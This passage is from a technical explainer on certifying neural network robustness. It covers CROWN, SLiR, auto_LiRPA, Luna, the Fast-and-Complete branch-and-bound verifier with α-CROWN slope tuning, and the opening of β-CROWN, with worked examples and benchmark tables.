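As the last column shows, the attack needed a change about four times as large as CROWN could certify on the two-layer MNIST network, and 11 to 13 times as large on the three deeper networks. Part of that gap may exist because the attack missed smaller changes that would have worked, but choosing better slopes by a fixed rule had clearly not closed it.

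### Activation functions with curves

Back-substitution needs only one line above the activation function and one below, both valid between $l$ and $u$, so CROWN extends to networks with activations other than ReLU. For the absolute value, for example, *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) notes that $\alpha z$ is a valid lower line for any $\alpha$ from −1 to 1.

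The sigmoid and tanh functions are S-shaped. They curve upwards (are convex) to the left of zero and downwards (are concave) to the right. CROWN handles them in three cases, much as for ReLU:

- If $l\ge0$, the curve is concave over the whole range. The straight line between its two ends lies below it, and a tangent at any point lies above it.
- If $u\le0$, the curve is convex, and the two lines swap roles.
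- If the range includes zero, the upper line starts at the left end of the curve and touches it at some point $d\ge0$. The lower line starts at the right end and touches it at some $d\le0$. If the touching point would fall outside the range, the line between the two ends takes its place.

No simple formula gives $d$, so CROWN finds it by binary search. For tanh between −1 and 2, the upper line touches the curve at about 0.46 and has a slope of about 0.82. The same method works for arctan. CROWN estimates that these curved functions added about 20 per cent to the running time. In CROWN's experiments, replacing some of the lines with parabolas gave better bounds on two-layer networks, but it turns the final minimisation into a quadratic problem that needs an iterative method.

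Deriving such lines by hand is slow work, and newer networks use activation functions that are harder to handle. GELU, which GPT and BERT use, and Swish, found in LLaMA, dip below zero before they rise. Kern and colleagues offer a general recipe, SLiR, for any such function $\sigma$. Fix a slope $m$ and shift the line up until it just clears the curve. The required constant is

$$b(m)=\max_{l\le z\le u}\big(\sigma(z)-mz\big),$$

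and taking the minimum instead gives a lower line. Every slope now yields a valid line, so a program can vary the slopes freely in search of a better output bound without having to prove each new line valid.

For some functions, such as tanh, the maximum is easy to compute. It must occur at $l$, at $u$ or at a point where the curve has slope $m$, and for tanh those points satisfy $\tanh z=\pm\sqrt{1-m}$. For others, such as Mish, a smooth function similar to Swish, SLiR encloses the curve between two chains of straight segments once, before the search starts. It places the segments using a known limit on the curve's steepness, and then works only with the segments.

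Some slopes are not worth considering because another line gives a tighter bound everywhere. Kern and colleagues show that the useful slopes are those that occur along the edge of the curve's convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains the curve. For an unstable ReLU, the hull is the triangle. The upper line therefore has one useful slope, $u/(u-l)$, while the lower line can usefully take any slope from 0 to 1, so $\alpha$ is the only parameter to choose in the ReLU relaxation.

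The comparison of SLiR with α-CROWN, the later version of CROWN with adjustable slopes, used 100 images for each network. The allowed change was 8/255 of the pixel range for MNIST and 1/255 for CIFAR-10. The columns headed "Limit" count the images on which a PGD attack found no counterexample, so no sound method could prove more images than that.

| Activation | MNIST: α-CROWN | MNIST: SLiR | Limit | CIFAR-10: α-CROWN | CIFAR-10: SLiR | Limit |
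|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GELU | 70 | 75 | 92 | 14 | 21 | 60 |
| Swish | 47 | 76 | 86 | 5 | 23 | 61 |
| Mish | 6 | 66 | 92 | 1 | 20 | 60 |
| LiSHT | 9 | 86 | 95 | 0 | 0 | 56 |

The difference was small where α-CROWN already had lines designed for the function. It has such lines for GELU, and on separate sigmoid and tanh networks the two methods were almost level, at 33 images each for sigmoid and 20 against 21 for tanh. The large differences were on functions such as Mish, which α-CROWN breaks down into simpler operations and relaxes separately. This makes the network effectively deeper, so the bounds get looser and take longer to compute.

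Most of SLiR's lead came from better starting lines. Before tuning any slopes, it had verified 72 of the MNIST images for GELU, 76 for Swish and 81 for LiSHT. Two older methods that construct close-fitting lines but do not tune them verified 72 and 73 images for GELU and 76 each for Swish. SLiR was usually slower than α-CROWN, taking 5,794 seconds against 3,488 for the GELU network on MNIST, though on Mish it took less than half as long. On CIFAR-10, it left undecided more than half of the images that survived the attack, for every function in the table.

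## How auto_LiRPA bounds any network on a GPU

CROWN was designed for a plain stack of layers, but many modern networks have paths that split and rejoin. Before 2020, researchers had to derive and program linear bounds by hand for each new kind of network, and separate papers did this for residual, graph and recurrent networks and for Transformers. *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (Xu, Shi et al., 2020) replaced these separate derivations with one procedure for all of these networks. Its library, auto_LiRPA, is named after "linear relaxation based perturbation analysis", a collective term for methods such as CROWN, DeepPoly and Wong–Kolter. The library now computes the bounds inside α,β-CROWN.

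### A network as a graph of operations

A computation graph breaks a calculation into elementary steps. Each node is one operation, such as a matrix multiplication, an addition or a ReLU, and arrows lead from it to the operations that use its result. PyTorch, a standard programming library for neural networks, uses these graphs to compute gradients. Each operation has a rule for its own derivative, and PyTorch chains the rules together, so nobody has to work out the gradient of a whole network by hand. auto_LiRPA handles linear bounds in the same way, with a rule for each operation that it chains through the graph.

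When the library works backwards from the output, an operation's rule takes the coefficients on the operation's result and turns them into coefficients on its inputs, plus a constant. Most networks need only three kinds of rule:

- An affine operation, such as a convolution or a fully connected layer, multiplies the coefficients by its weights. This is exact.
- A nonlinear function of one variable, such as ReLU or tanh, replaces each term with the upper or lower line, depending on the coefficient's sign, as in CROWN.
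- A function of two variables, such as a product $xy$, needs a plane above it and one below. If $x\ge l_x$ and $y\ge l_y$, then $(x-l_x)(y-l_y)\ge 0$, which rearranges to the lower plane $xy\ge l_yx+l_xy-l_xl_y$. The attention layers of Transformers contain such products.

The output node starts with a coefficient of 1 and every other node with 0. The library applies the output node's rule, adds the resulting coefficients to those stored at its input nodes, and moves on to the next node. It processes a node only after it has processed every node that uses that node's result. At the end, only the network's inputs have non-zero coefficients, and the result is the bound $c^{\top}x+d$.

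A small example shows why the shares must be added up. Let $f=2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(h)-h$ with $h$ between −1 and 1. This equals $|h|$, so its minimum is 0. The path through the ReLU passes back $2\alpha h$ and the direct path passes back $-h$, for a total of $(2\alpha-1)h$. With $\alpha=\tfrac12$ the two terms cancel and the bound is exactly 0, whereas bounding the two paths separately gives −1. If $h$ were the output of another ReLU, the sign of the total would determine which line to use there, so the library has to compute the total first.

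With auto_LiRPA, a user writes the network in PyTorch as usual, wraps it in an object from the library, specifies how far the input may vary and calls `compute_bounds`. If the library does not support an operation, the user has to supply its bounding rule, as auto_LiRPA's *Custom Operators* guide explains. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports that the supported operations now include division, trigonometric functions, GELU and softmax. Engineers can therefore put a neural controller and the equations of the machine it steers into one graph and bound the whole expression.

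### Forward, backward and mixed modes

Unlike a gradient, which describes the function at one point, a bound must hold over a whole region, so the rule for a nonlinear operation depends on the range of that operation's input. For a ReLU, the pre-activation bounds $l$ and $u$ give this range. The method used to find them largely determines how much computation bounding the network takes.

Backward mode is the back-substitution of the previous section. Forward mode starts at the input and computes a lower and an upper bound for every neuron as linear functions of the input. Let $r$ be the compute needed to run the network once, $D_x$ the number of inputs that vary, $D_y$ the number of outputs, and $N$ the number of neurons and outputs that need bounds. Forward mode stores about $D_x$ coefficients per neuron, so it takes about $D_x r$ compute. One backward calculation stores about $D_y$ coefficients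 per neuron and takes about $D_y r$ compute. The last column below gives the compute in multiples of $r$, ignoring constant factors, for a CIFAR-10 classifier with 3,072 inputs, 10 outputs and 100,000 hidden neurons.

| Bounds on hidden neurons | Bounds on the output | Cost | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| intervals | intervals | $r$ | 1 |
| intervals | backward | $D_y r$ | 10 |
| forward | forward | $D_x r$ | 3,072 |
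| forward | backward | $(D_x+D_y)\,r$ | 3,082 |
| backward | backward | $N r$ | about 100,000 |

The last row is full CROWN, which runs a separate backward calculation for every hidden neuron. Li and colleagues say backward bound propagation takes about as long as an ordinary gradient pass, which is true for a single output once the ranges of the hidden neurons are known. For training, where speed matters most, Xu and colleagues recommend intervals followed by one backward calculation. Forward mode suits networks with few inputs and many outputs, such as some image generators.

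Backward bounds can be much tighter, as a small example from Xu and colleagues shows. Let $x_1$ range over $[-2,2]$ and $x_2$ over $[-1,3]$, and let

$$f=-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(4\hat z_1-2\hat z_2)+\mathrm{ReLU}(2\hat z_1+\hat z_2),$$

where $\hat z_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1+x_2)$ and $\hat z_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(-3x_1+4x_2)$. The true minimum is −33. With every lower slope set to 0, intervals and forward mode both give a lower bound of −56, while backward mode gives −42. In backward mode, the first outer ReLU contributes $-3.5\hat z_1$ and the second $+2\hat z_1$, so only $-1.5\hat z_1$ remains to be relaxed. Forward mode has already replaced $\hat z_1$ with separate upper and lower bounds by the time the two terms meet, so they can't cancel in this way.

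A program can skip many backward calculations without losing precision. GPUPoly, the verifier introduced in *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs*, first computes intervals for all neurons. It then computes backward bounds only for the neurons that the intervals leave unstable, because the others need no relaxation.

### Why the calculation suits a GPU

A GPU has thousands of small arithmetic units and is fast only when they can all work at once. Back-substitution allows this because almost all the work within a layer can run in parallel. Each entry of a matrix product is a separate sum, so the units can compute the entries at the same time. The ReLU step can also process each coefficient separately, since it needs only the coefficient's sign and the lines for its neuron. The layers must still be processed in order.

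One calculation can also bound many regions. The network's weights are the same for every region and only the ranges and slopes differ, so the regions' coefficients can be stacked into one large array. For 1,000 regions, 10 outputs and two successive layers of 1,000 neurons, the step between the layers multiplies an array of 10,000 rows by the weight matrix. This takes ten billion multiplications and about as many additions. A GPU that performs ten trillion operations a second could finish in about two milliseconds at full speed.

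Linear programs are harder to speed up in this way. The simplex method, a standard way to solve them, moves from one corner of the set of allowed solutions to a better neighbouring corner, and no move can start until the last one ends. Different programs can run on different processor cores, but a server has tens of cores rather than thousands. *Fast and Complete* (2020) replaced most of the linear programs in a branch-and-bound search with backward bounds, and its verifier, running on one GPU, was about ten times as fast as existing verifiers based on linear programming.

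GPUPoly shows roughly how much faster the same bounds can be computed on a GPU. On an MNIST network with 88,000 neurons, the CPU version of DeepPoly took a median of 271 seconds per image on a 14-core machine, and GPUPoly took 0.27 seconds. Both proved the same 428 of 495 images robust. Some of the speedup came from skipping neurons whose ranges were already good enough, rather than from the hardware.

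A CPU method is sometimes the better choice. *Fit-LRP* (2026) describes a "CPU-centric" method that solves the last bounding step exactly with linear programming. On some hard problems about physical control systems, this method outperformed leading GPU searches, and its exact bounds left far fewer regions to examine.

### Where memory runs out

The stacked coefficients have to fit in the GPU's memory. For one layer, there is a coefficient for every combination of region, bounded quantity and neuron. With $B$ regions, $S$ bounded quantities, $n$ neurons and four bytes per number, the lower bounds alone need $4BSn$ bytes:

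| Regions $B$ | Quantities bounded $S$ | Layer width $n$ | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 outputs | 10,000 | 0.4 GB |
| 1 | 10,000 neurons | 10,000 | 0.4 GB |
| 1,000 | 10,000 neurons | 10,000 | 400 GB |
| 1 | 100,000 neurons | 100,000 | 40 GB |

Computing upper bounds as well doubles these figures. Bounding ten outputs over a thousand regions is easy, but recomputing the range of every hidden neuron in each region takes far more memory than an 80 GB card has. With 100,000 neurons per layer, doing this for even one region is a problem.

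One way to save memory is to process the neurons in chunks. Another, for convolutional layers, is to store only the nonzero coefficients. Most coefficients in these layers are zero because each neuron depends on only a small patch of the layer before it. GPUPoly does both, and handled a network of nearly a million neurons on a 16 GB card. General-purpose PyTorch implementations, which also store the zeros, ran out of memory at about 170,000 neurons.

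Tuning the lower slopes $\alpha$ takes more memory, because each region and each bounded output can have its own slope for every neuron. In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) measured this on an MNIST network with six layers of 256 neurons. The slopes took about 1.5 GB for a batch of 4,096 regions, compared with 1.5 MB for the network's weights. auto_LiRPA's *Bound Options* documentation describes a setting that makes all the neurons of a layer share one set of slopes when the library bounds those neurons, which saves memory but loosens the bounds slightly.

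Using two GPUs has limited benefits. When Vorobyov and Ilyushin divided only the weights between two cards, the bounds stayed identical to the last bit and peak memory fell by 34 to 39 per cent on very wide networks. This saved almost no memory during a branch-and-bound search, because the slopes took up most of it. When they also divided the coefficients, peak memory on a network with one huge hidden layer fell from 26.8 GB to 13.5 GB. In deeper networks, however, their program had to use intervals for some hidden neurons, and the output bounds of a six-layer network changed by more than 700.

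### What the library made possible in 2020

Xu and colleagues tested auto_LiRPA mainly on training. Like Wong and Kolter, they trained networks to reduce an upper limit on the worst-case loss, but they found a cheaper way to compute that limit. If $m_k$ is the margin of the right class over class $k$ (with $m_k=0$ for the right class itself), the usual loss is

$$\log\sum_{k}e^{-m_k}.$$

Earlier methods bounded every margin and put the results into this formula. "Loss fusion" makes the sum the output of the graph and bounds that single number, so $D_y$ falls from the number of classes to 1. Given the same ranges for the hidden neurons and the margins, the resulting bound is at least as tight as the one from earlier methods.

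On four GPUs, one pass through the CIFAR-10 training data with a seven-layer convolutional network took 12 seconds with ordinary training, 56 with the earlier method and 33 with loss fusion. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the earlier method ran out of memory for every network tested. Loss fusion took three to five times as long as ordinary training, a far smaller overhead than Wong and Kolter's. Much of this speed came from using intervals for the hidden neurons.

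The guarantees were still weak. At $\varepsilon=8/255$, the best CIFAR-10 network had a provable error limit of 66.62 per cent, so it was certified on only a third of the test images. It misclassified 53.71 per cent of the unaltered images. Training the same architecture with intervals alone gave a limit of 69.56 per cent. On ImageNet with 1,000 classes and images shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, the limit was 91.27 per cent at $\varepsilon=1/255$.

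One test compared the modes on film-review sentences in which an adversary could replace up to six words with synonyms. For an ordinarily trained Transformer with 82.0 per cent accuracy, intervals certified 0.6 per cent of the sentences, forward mode 35.0 per cent, and forward followed by backward mode 38.7 per cent. Training with the bounds raised the certified share to 77.4 per cent but lowered ordinary accuracy by about four percentage points.

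### Luna, a second implementation

auto_LiRPA is written in Python, which makes it awkward to call from verifiers written in other languages. LeCates and Wu (2026), in *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks*, present a C++ program that computes intervals, CROWN bounds and α-CROWN bounds, which use gradient steps to tune the slopes. They compared it with auto_LiRPA on 11 of the 16 regular benchmark sets from VNN-COMP 2025, giving both programs 20 tuning steps. Luna did not yet support the operations in the other sets.

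The table shows five of the sets, run on an NVIDIA A100 GPU. Width is the average distance between the lower and upper bounds on an output, so smaller is better.

| Benchmark | Width, Luna | Width, auto_LiRPA | Time, Luna | Time, auto_LiRPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (collision avoidance) | 863.74 | 879.27 | 3.94 s | 13.06 s |
| CIFAR-100 (images) | 4.23 | 4.23 | 13.32 s | 25.37 s |
| CORA (images) | 12,073.44 | 12,067.99 | 5.25 s | 11.93 s |
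| LinearizeNN (controllers) | 43.44 | 48.35 | 4.95 s | 11.92 s |
| TLL (lattice networks) | 293.12 | 303.24 | 14.45 s | 21.22 s |

Luna's bounds were tighter than auto_LiRPA's on six of the 11 sets, equal on four and very slightly looser on one. Luna also ran 1.5 to 3.8 times as fast. On small networks, much of the time saved was start-up time, which was 0.5 seconds for Luna and 4.8 seconds for auto_LiRPA. On CIFAR-100, the gap was 12 seconds, which is too large for start-up time alone to explain.

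LeCates and Wu attribute the tighter bounds partly to how Luna handles hidden neurons. Luna tunes the slopes used to compute their ranges together with the slopes for the output, and never replaces a range with a looser one. By default, auto_LiRPA tunes only the bounds of the last layer. Both programs ran with their default settings except for the number and size of the tuning steps, so some of the difference may come from the defaults rather than the new code.

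For small networks, the GPU runs were slower than the runs on 40 CPU cores. On ACAS Xu, Luna's average time rose from 1.41 to 3.94 seconds and auto_LiRPA's from 6.19 to 13.06, although the two sets of runs used different machines. Bounding one input set at a time on a 300-neuron network is too little work to occupy a GPU, but a branch-and-bound search can supply thousands of regions to bound at once.

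## How Fast-and-Complete checks many regions at once

A GPU can bound thousands of regions in one batch, but this helps little if the search sends each region to a linear-programming solver. In 2020, Kaidi Xu, Huan Zhang and colleagues replaced the solver inside branch and bound with back-substitution. They presented the work as *Fast and Complete* at ICLR 2021, and later papers call the verifier Fast-and-Complete.

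Simply replacing the linear program with CROWN doesn't work well, because CROWN's bounds with fixed slopes are usually much looser. Fast-and-Complete therefore adds a fast way to tune the slopes, now known as α-CROWN. It also keeps the linear program solver for occasional use, because back-substitution misses contradictions between splits.

### The loop

Fast-and-Complete keeps a list of open regions, those it has not yet ruled out. It takes up to $n$ of them at a time, and GPU memory limits this batch size.

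1. Compute a tuned lower bound on $f$ over the whole input set. If it is positive, the property holds. If not, put the input set on the list as the first open region.
2. Take $n$ regions off the list, or all of them if there are fewer.
3. Choose one unstable neuron in each region, using a quick estimate of how much the split would raise the bound. Different regions can split on different neurons.
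4. Split every region in two, which gives $2n$ children. In the active half, set the chosen neuron's lower bound $l$ to 0, and in the inactive half set its upper bound $u$ to 0. Its ReLU is now linear in both halves.
5. Bound all $2n$ children together on the GPU.
6. Discard the children with positive bounds and put the rest back on the list.
7. Repeat from step 2 until the list is empty or a counterexample turns up.

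After each round, the lowest bound on the list is a valid lower bound for the whole input set, so even an unfinished search gives a usable result. To detect violations, Fast-and-Complete also computes an upper bound on $f$ in each region. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), a successor by most of the same researchers, instead runs the network at the input where the linear lower bound is smallest.

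When the list of regions is short, much of the GPU is idle. *Fast and Complete* notes that a batch can also split a single region several levels deep at once. For example, splitting on three neurons gives eight subregions to bound together. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) still builds on the same cycle of picking, splitting, bounding and filtering regions.

### Tuning the lower slopes

The lower line $\alpha z$ lies below the ReLU for every $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. CROWN chooses $\alpha$ by a fixed rule, whereas α-CROWN searches for the value that gives the best bound. Consider

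$$f(x_1,x_2)=0.5+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)$$

with both inputs between −1 and 1. The ReLU has a positive coefficient, so back-substitution uses its lower line:

$$f\ \ge\ 0.5+\alpha(x_1+x_2)\ \ge\ 0.5-2\alpha.$$

CROWN's rule sets $\alpha=1$ here because $l=-2$ and $u=2$, and the resulting bound of −1.5 proves nothing. With $\alpha=0$, the bound is 0.5, the true minimum.

A program can find the better slope by following the gradient. The derivative of $0.5-2\alpha$ with respect to $\alpha$ is −2, so the bound rises as $\alpha$ falls. With a step size of 0.2, each full step lowers $\alpha$ by 0.4:

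| Step | $\alpha$ | Lower bound on $f$ |
|---|---|---|
| start | 1 | −1.5 |
| 1 | 0.6 | −0.7 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.5 |

The third step would take $\alpha$ to −0.2, where the line is no longer valid, so the program sets $\alpha$ to 0 instead. Every bound in the table is valid, so the program can stop after any step. Here it could stop after the second, when the bound first becomes positive.

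In a real network, PyTorch computes the derivatives for all the slopes together, since back-substitution consists of differentiable operations. Each step needs another pass through the network, so the tighter bounds take more computation, as LeCates and Wu note. Fast-and-Complete takes 100 steps for the whole input set but at most 10 for each batch of children, and it stops sooner if the bounds turn positive or no longer improve. Gradient steps may miss the best slopes, which can make the bound looser, but it remains valid.

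Some looseness remains even with the best slopes. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces it to the pre-activation ranges. A layer can usually produce only some of the combinations of values within these ranges, but the lines must hold for all of them, so they are looser than necessary. If every combination were possible, some choice of $\alpha$ would give the exact minimum for that layer. The loss can be especially large when the input set is a ball, because the corners of the smallest box around an $n$-dimensional ball are $\sqrt n$ times as far from the centre as the ball's surface.

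### Why tuning can beat a linear program

If the ranges of the hidden neurons are fixed, the best possible slopes give the same bound as the linear program with full triangles. α-CROWN can give a tighter bound because it also changes those ranges. The ranges are also computed by back-substitution, so they depend on the slopes in earlier layers, and a gradient step can tighten a hidden neuron's range and the output bound at the same time.

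A network with two hidden layers of one neuron each shows the effect. Let

$$q=-0.5-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2),\qquad f=0.5-\mathrm{ReLU}(q),$$

with the same inputs as before. Since $q$ is never above −0.5, the second neuron is always inactive and $f$ is always 0.5. Three methods give different lower bounds:

- CROWN, with $\alpha=1$ at the first neuron, puts $q$ between −2.5 and 1.5. The second neuron then looks unstable, and the bound on $f$ is −1.
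- A linear program that takes this range as given does better. It requires the first neuron's output to be at least 0, so $q$ can't exceed −0.5. But the upper line for the second neuron still spans the range from −2.5 to 1.5, and at $q=-0.5$ it allows an output of 0.75. The bound is −0.25.
- α-CROWN lowers $\alpha$ at the first neuron. Once $\alpha$ is below 0.25, the upper bound on $q$ is negative, so the second neuron is provably inactive. Its relaxation disappears and the bound is 0.5.

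A linear program could also find the correct range for $q$, but only by solving a separate problem for that neuron. The ranges can't be made variables in the original program, because the constraints would no longer be linear.

*Fast and Complete* plots a similar comparison. The linear program's bound was much tighter than the bound from untuned slopes, but tuning the slopes quickly made their bound the tighter of the two. A new linear program built from the tuned ranges gave a bound only slightly tighter than the tuned slopes did.

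Fast-and-Complete reduces the computation needed for this tuning by using the same slope for a given neuron in every bound it computes. Wang and colleagues note that each hidden neuron's range could have its own set of slopes, but for $L$ layers of $d$ neurons, the number of slopes would then grow in proportion to $L^2d^2$ instead of $Ld$, so they share slopes within each layer. They also found it too slow to recompute all the hidden ranges for every region, so they compute them once for the whole input set and afterwards update only the neurons they split. This loosens the bounds but lets the search get through more regions, which helped on most of their networks. α,β-CROWN still includes joint tuning of hidden and output bounds, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025).

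### The main example as a search tree

Tuning doesn't help with the two-neuron network of the earlier sections,

$$f=2.5-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2),$$

because both coefficients are negative and the bound uses only upper lines, which have no free slope. The search has to split instead:

| Region | Linear lower bound on $f$ | Smallest value | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| whole square | $0.5-x_1$ | −0.5 | split on $x_1+x_2$ |
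| $x_1+x_2<0$ | $1.5-\tfrac12(x_1-x_2)$ | 0.5 | discard |
| $x_1+x_2\ge0$ | $1.5-\tfrac32x_1-\tfrac12x_2$ | −0.5 | split on $x_1-x_2$ |
| $x_1+x_2\ge0,\ x_1-x_2<0$ | $2.5-x_1-x_2$ | 0.5 | discard |
| $x_1+x_2\ge0,\ x_1-x_2\ge0$ | $2.5-2x_1$ | 0.5 | discard |

The list is now empty, so $f$ is positive on the whole square. The proof takes five bounds in three rounds: one for the square, two for its halves and two for the last pair of regions.

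The first split settles one half and leaves the other, where $x_1+x_2\ge0$, with a lower bound of −0.5. In that half, the first neuron's output is now exact, but the second neuron keeps its old range and upper line. The bound is lowest at the corner $x_1=x_2=1$, where the first neuron outputs 2 and the upper line allows the second to output 1, although it really outputs 0. More generally, *Closing the Loop* explains that a split may fail to tighten the bound because back-substitution can't carry the split's condition over to the other neurons.

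### Regions with contradictory splits

Ignoring these conditions can also prevent the search from finishing. Suppose that whenever one neuron is inactive, another must be too. The search may still create a region where the first is inactive and the second is active. It should discard this region because no input belongs to it. But back-substitution replaces the first ReLU with zero and the second with its input, then minimises the result over the entire input set. If the minimum is negative, the empty region stays on the list.

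Fast-and-Complete proves that branch and bound with these bounds alone is incomplete, even after splitting every unstable neuron. In its counterexample, two neurons always receive the same input, and the bound in the contradictory regions stays at −1 although $f$ is 0 everywhere. Some earlier papers assumed that the search was complete with any sound bound. The verifier is still sound, since an empty region left on the list can only leave a true property unproved.

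A linear program includes every split as a constraint, so the solver can detect when no input satisfies them all. According to a second theorem in *Fast and Complete*, the search is complete if a linear program detects every empty leaf. The proof assumes that back-substitution is exact in the other leaves, but it can be inexact. One example is $f=0.2+\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-0.5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ for $x$ between −1 and 1, with a separate neuron for each ReLU. In the leaf where both are active, $f=0.2+0.5x$ has a minimum of 0.2, at $x=0$, but back-substitution minimises over the entire input set and gives −0.3.

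The algorithm avoids this problem because it uses the solver to bound regions as well as to find empty ones. It calls the solver when the list grows beyond 12,000 regions, a limit set by GPU memory, and gives the solver the hidden ranges that α-CROWN has tightened. If the solver rules out a region, the algorithm tries the region's parent next, since ruling out the parent removes all its descendants. β-CROWN later made the solver unnecessary by building the splits into the bound.

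### Results on CIFAR-10

The team tested three robustly trained convolutional networks, Base (3,172 ReLU neurons), Wide (6,244) and Deep (3,756). For each property, the verifier checks whether changes of up to $\varepsilon$ to a particular image can make the network score one specific wrong class above the correct one. Jingyue Lu and M. Pawan Kumar had assembled these properties and graded those for Base by how long BaBSR, an earlier verifier, took to solve them. Easy properties took less than 800 seconds and hard ones more than 2,400.

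BaBSR solves a linear program for each region and uses a simple score to choose which neuron to split. GNN-online also relies on linear programs but uses a trained neural network to choose its splits. The third competing method, BDD+, already computed its bounds on a GPU. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2021) present an extended version of it in *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition*. They describe back-substitution as evaluating the linear program's dual at a single suboptimal point. Their method instead improves the dual solution step by step, and solves several hundred linear programs at once on one GPU.

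Every verifier had one CPU core, one GPU and an hour per property. The table gives the average time in seconds, with the share of properties that timed out in brackets.

| Properties | BaBSR | GNN-online | BDD+ | Fast-and-Complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, easy | 522 (0%) | 207 (0%) | 15.7 (0%) | 11.9 (0%) |
| Base, medium | 1,335 (0%) | 638 (0.4%) | 51.9 (0.4%) | 42.0 (0%) |
| Base, hard | 2,875 (35.2%) | 1,255 (15.6%) | 628 (13.4%) | 634 (13.0%) |
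| Wide | 3,326 (50.3%) | 1,642 (19.0%) | 511 (11.4%) | 375 (8.5%) |
| Deep | 2,855 (54.0%) | 1,846 (18.4%) | 230 (4.4%) | 81.6 (1.6%) |

Fast-and-Complete was 4.5 to 44 times as fast as BaBSR. Its lead over BDD+ was much smaller, and the two took about the same time on the hard Base properties. If each timeout counts as 3,600 seconds, timeouts make up about three-quarters of Fast-and-Complete's average time on those properties.

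Fast-and-Complete processed 140 to 1,000 times as many regions per second as BaBSR, but its overall speedup was smaller because it needed to examine more regions. On the easy Base properties, which both verifiers always solved, it examined 2,589 regions on average, compared with 585 for BaBSR. BaBSR's linear programs use the split conditions, so each split can tighten the bounds more.

The team also measured the effect of tuning and batching separately. All times are averages in seconds.

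| Version | Base, easy | Base, medium | Base, hard | Wide | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BaBSR | 522 | 1,335 | 2,875 | 3,326 | 2,855 |
| batches, fixed slopes | 587 | 1,470 | 3,014 | 3,457 | 2,999 |
| tuned slopes, one region at a time | 94 | 362 | 1,384 | 737 | 287 |
| tuned slopes and batches | 11.9 | 42.0 | 634 | 375 | 81.6 |

With fixed slopes, the search was slightly slower than BaBSR even when a GPU processed hundreds of regions at once. Tuning the slopes alone made it 2 to 10 times as fast as BaBSR, and batching sped it up by another factor of 2 to 9. Even on a single CPU core with no GPU, the full method was much faster than BaBSR.

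### What parallelism buys

Every split can double the number of open regions. If the search never discards any, there are $2^d$ of them after $d$ levels. A GPU that bounds $B$ regions at once can therefore handle a full level at depth $\log_2 B$ in one batch:

| Regions bounded at once | Levels of full splitting |
|---|---|
| 16 | 4 |
| 1,024 | 10 |
| 8,192 | 13 |
| 262,144 | 18 |

Wang and colleagues mostly used batches of 1,024 to 4,096 regions, which split into up to 8,192 children. But for their largest networks, only 8 or 10 regions fitted on a 24 GB card, so batching gained them about four levels of splitting. Vorobyov and Ilyushin report that auto_LiRPA can now batch up to hundreds of thousands of regions, or about 18 levels.

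These gains are small for a tree that can have hundreds of levels. With 60 unstable neurons, a full tree has $2^{60}$ leaves. Bounding them all would take about 4.5 million years at one batch of 8,192 per second, compared with about 37 billion years at one leaf per second.

Pruning slows the growth in the number of open regions. If 60 per cent of children survive at each level, each split leaves an average of 1.2 survivors, and the number of open regions takes about 49 levels to reach 8,192, compared with 13 when every child survives. If fewer than half survive, the number of open regions shrinks on average and eventually reaches zero. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* gives this as the reason for tightening bounds after each split.

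An experiment with β-CROWN shows that checking many more regions can have little effect on the number of timeouts. Wang and colleagues ran the same search on one CPU core and on a GPU, with 100 properties for each network. On the Base network, the GPU examined 26 times as many regions, an average of 208,018 against 7,886. The average time fell from 249 to 118 seconds, but the share of timeouts fell only from 4 to 3 per cent.

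Another GPU search uses a relaxation tighter than the triangle. On Base, Fast-and-Complete examined about 120,000 regions per property and timed out on 17 per cent of properties, while the tighter method examined about 12,000 and timed out on 7 per cent. On Deep, Fast-and-Complete was faster, taking 106 seconds on average compared with 190 for the tighter method. Each method's figures come from its own paper, so differences in hardware may affect the times.

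The best balance between tight bounds and fast ones therefore depends on the problem. *GEAR* (2026), a solver for general nonlinear optimisation, also favours speed. It processes thousands of boxes in one GPU step, whereas classical solvers usually solve a strengthened linear program for each box. For neural networks, *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* argues that searches with fast but imprecise bounds become less effective as networks get larger and harder to verify. Chiu and colleagues report that such searches also become less effective as $\varepsilon$ grows, because more neurons become unstable and the relaxation of each one gets looser.

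## How β-CROWN makes the bound use the splits

In each region a split creates, the chosen neuron's ReLU is linear and its pre-activation has a known sign. Fast-and-Complete's bounds use only the linearity, so they can be loose even in a leaf and can fail to show that a region is empty. β-CROWN (Wang et al., 2021) also uses the sign in back-substitution by adding one adjustable number per split.

### The missing condition

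In the earlier example, $f=0.5+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)$ and both inputs are between −1 and 1. Fixing the neuron as active restricts the region to inputs with $x_1+x_2\ge0$, so $f$ is at least 0.5 there. Back-substitution replaces the ReLU with $x_1+x_2$, which is exact in this region, but then minimises $0.5+x_1+x_2$ over the whole square. This gives a lower bound of −1.5, reached at $x_1=x_2=-1$, which is outside the region.

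The split has made the bound worse. On the undivided square, α-CROWN could lower the slope $\alpha$ to 0 and reach a bound of 0.5. In the half where the neuron is active, its slope is fixed at 1, so there is nothing left to tune. A verifier can keep the old bound, since a bound that holds on the whole square also holds on half of it, but then the split has not improved the bound in that half.

Wang and colleagues found a way to impose $x_1+x_2\ge0$ within the backward pass, with the same effect as a constraint in a linear program.

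### A multiplier for each split

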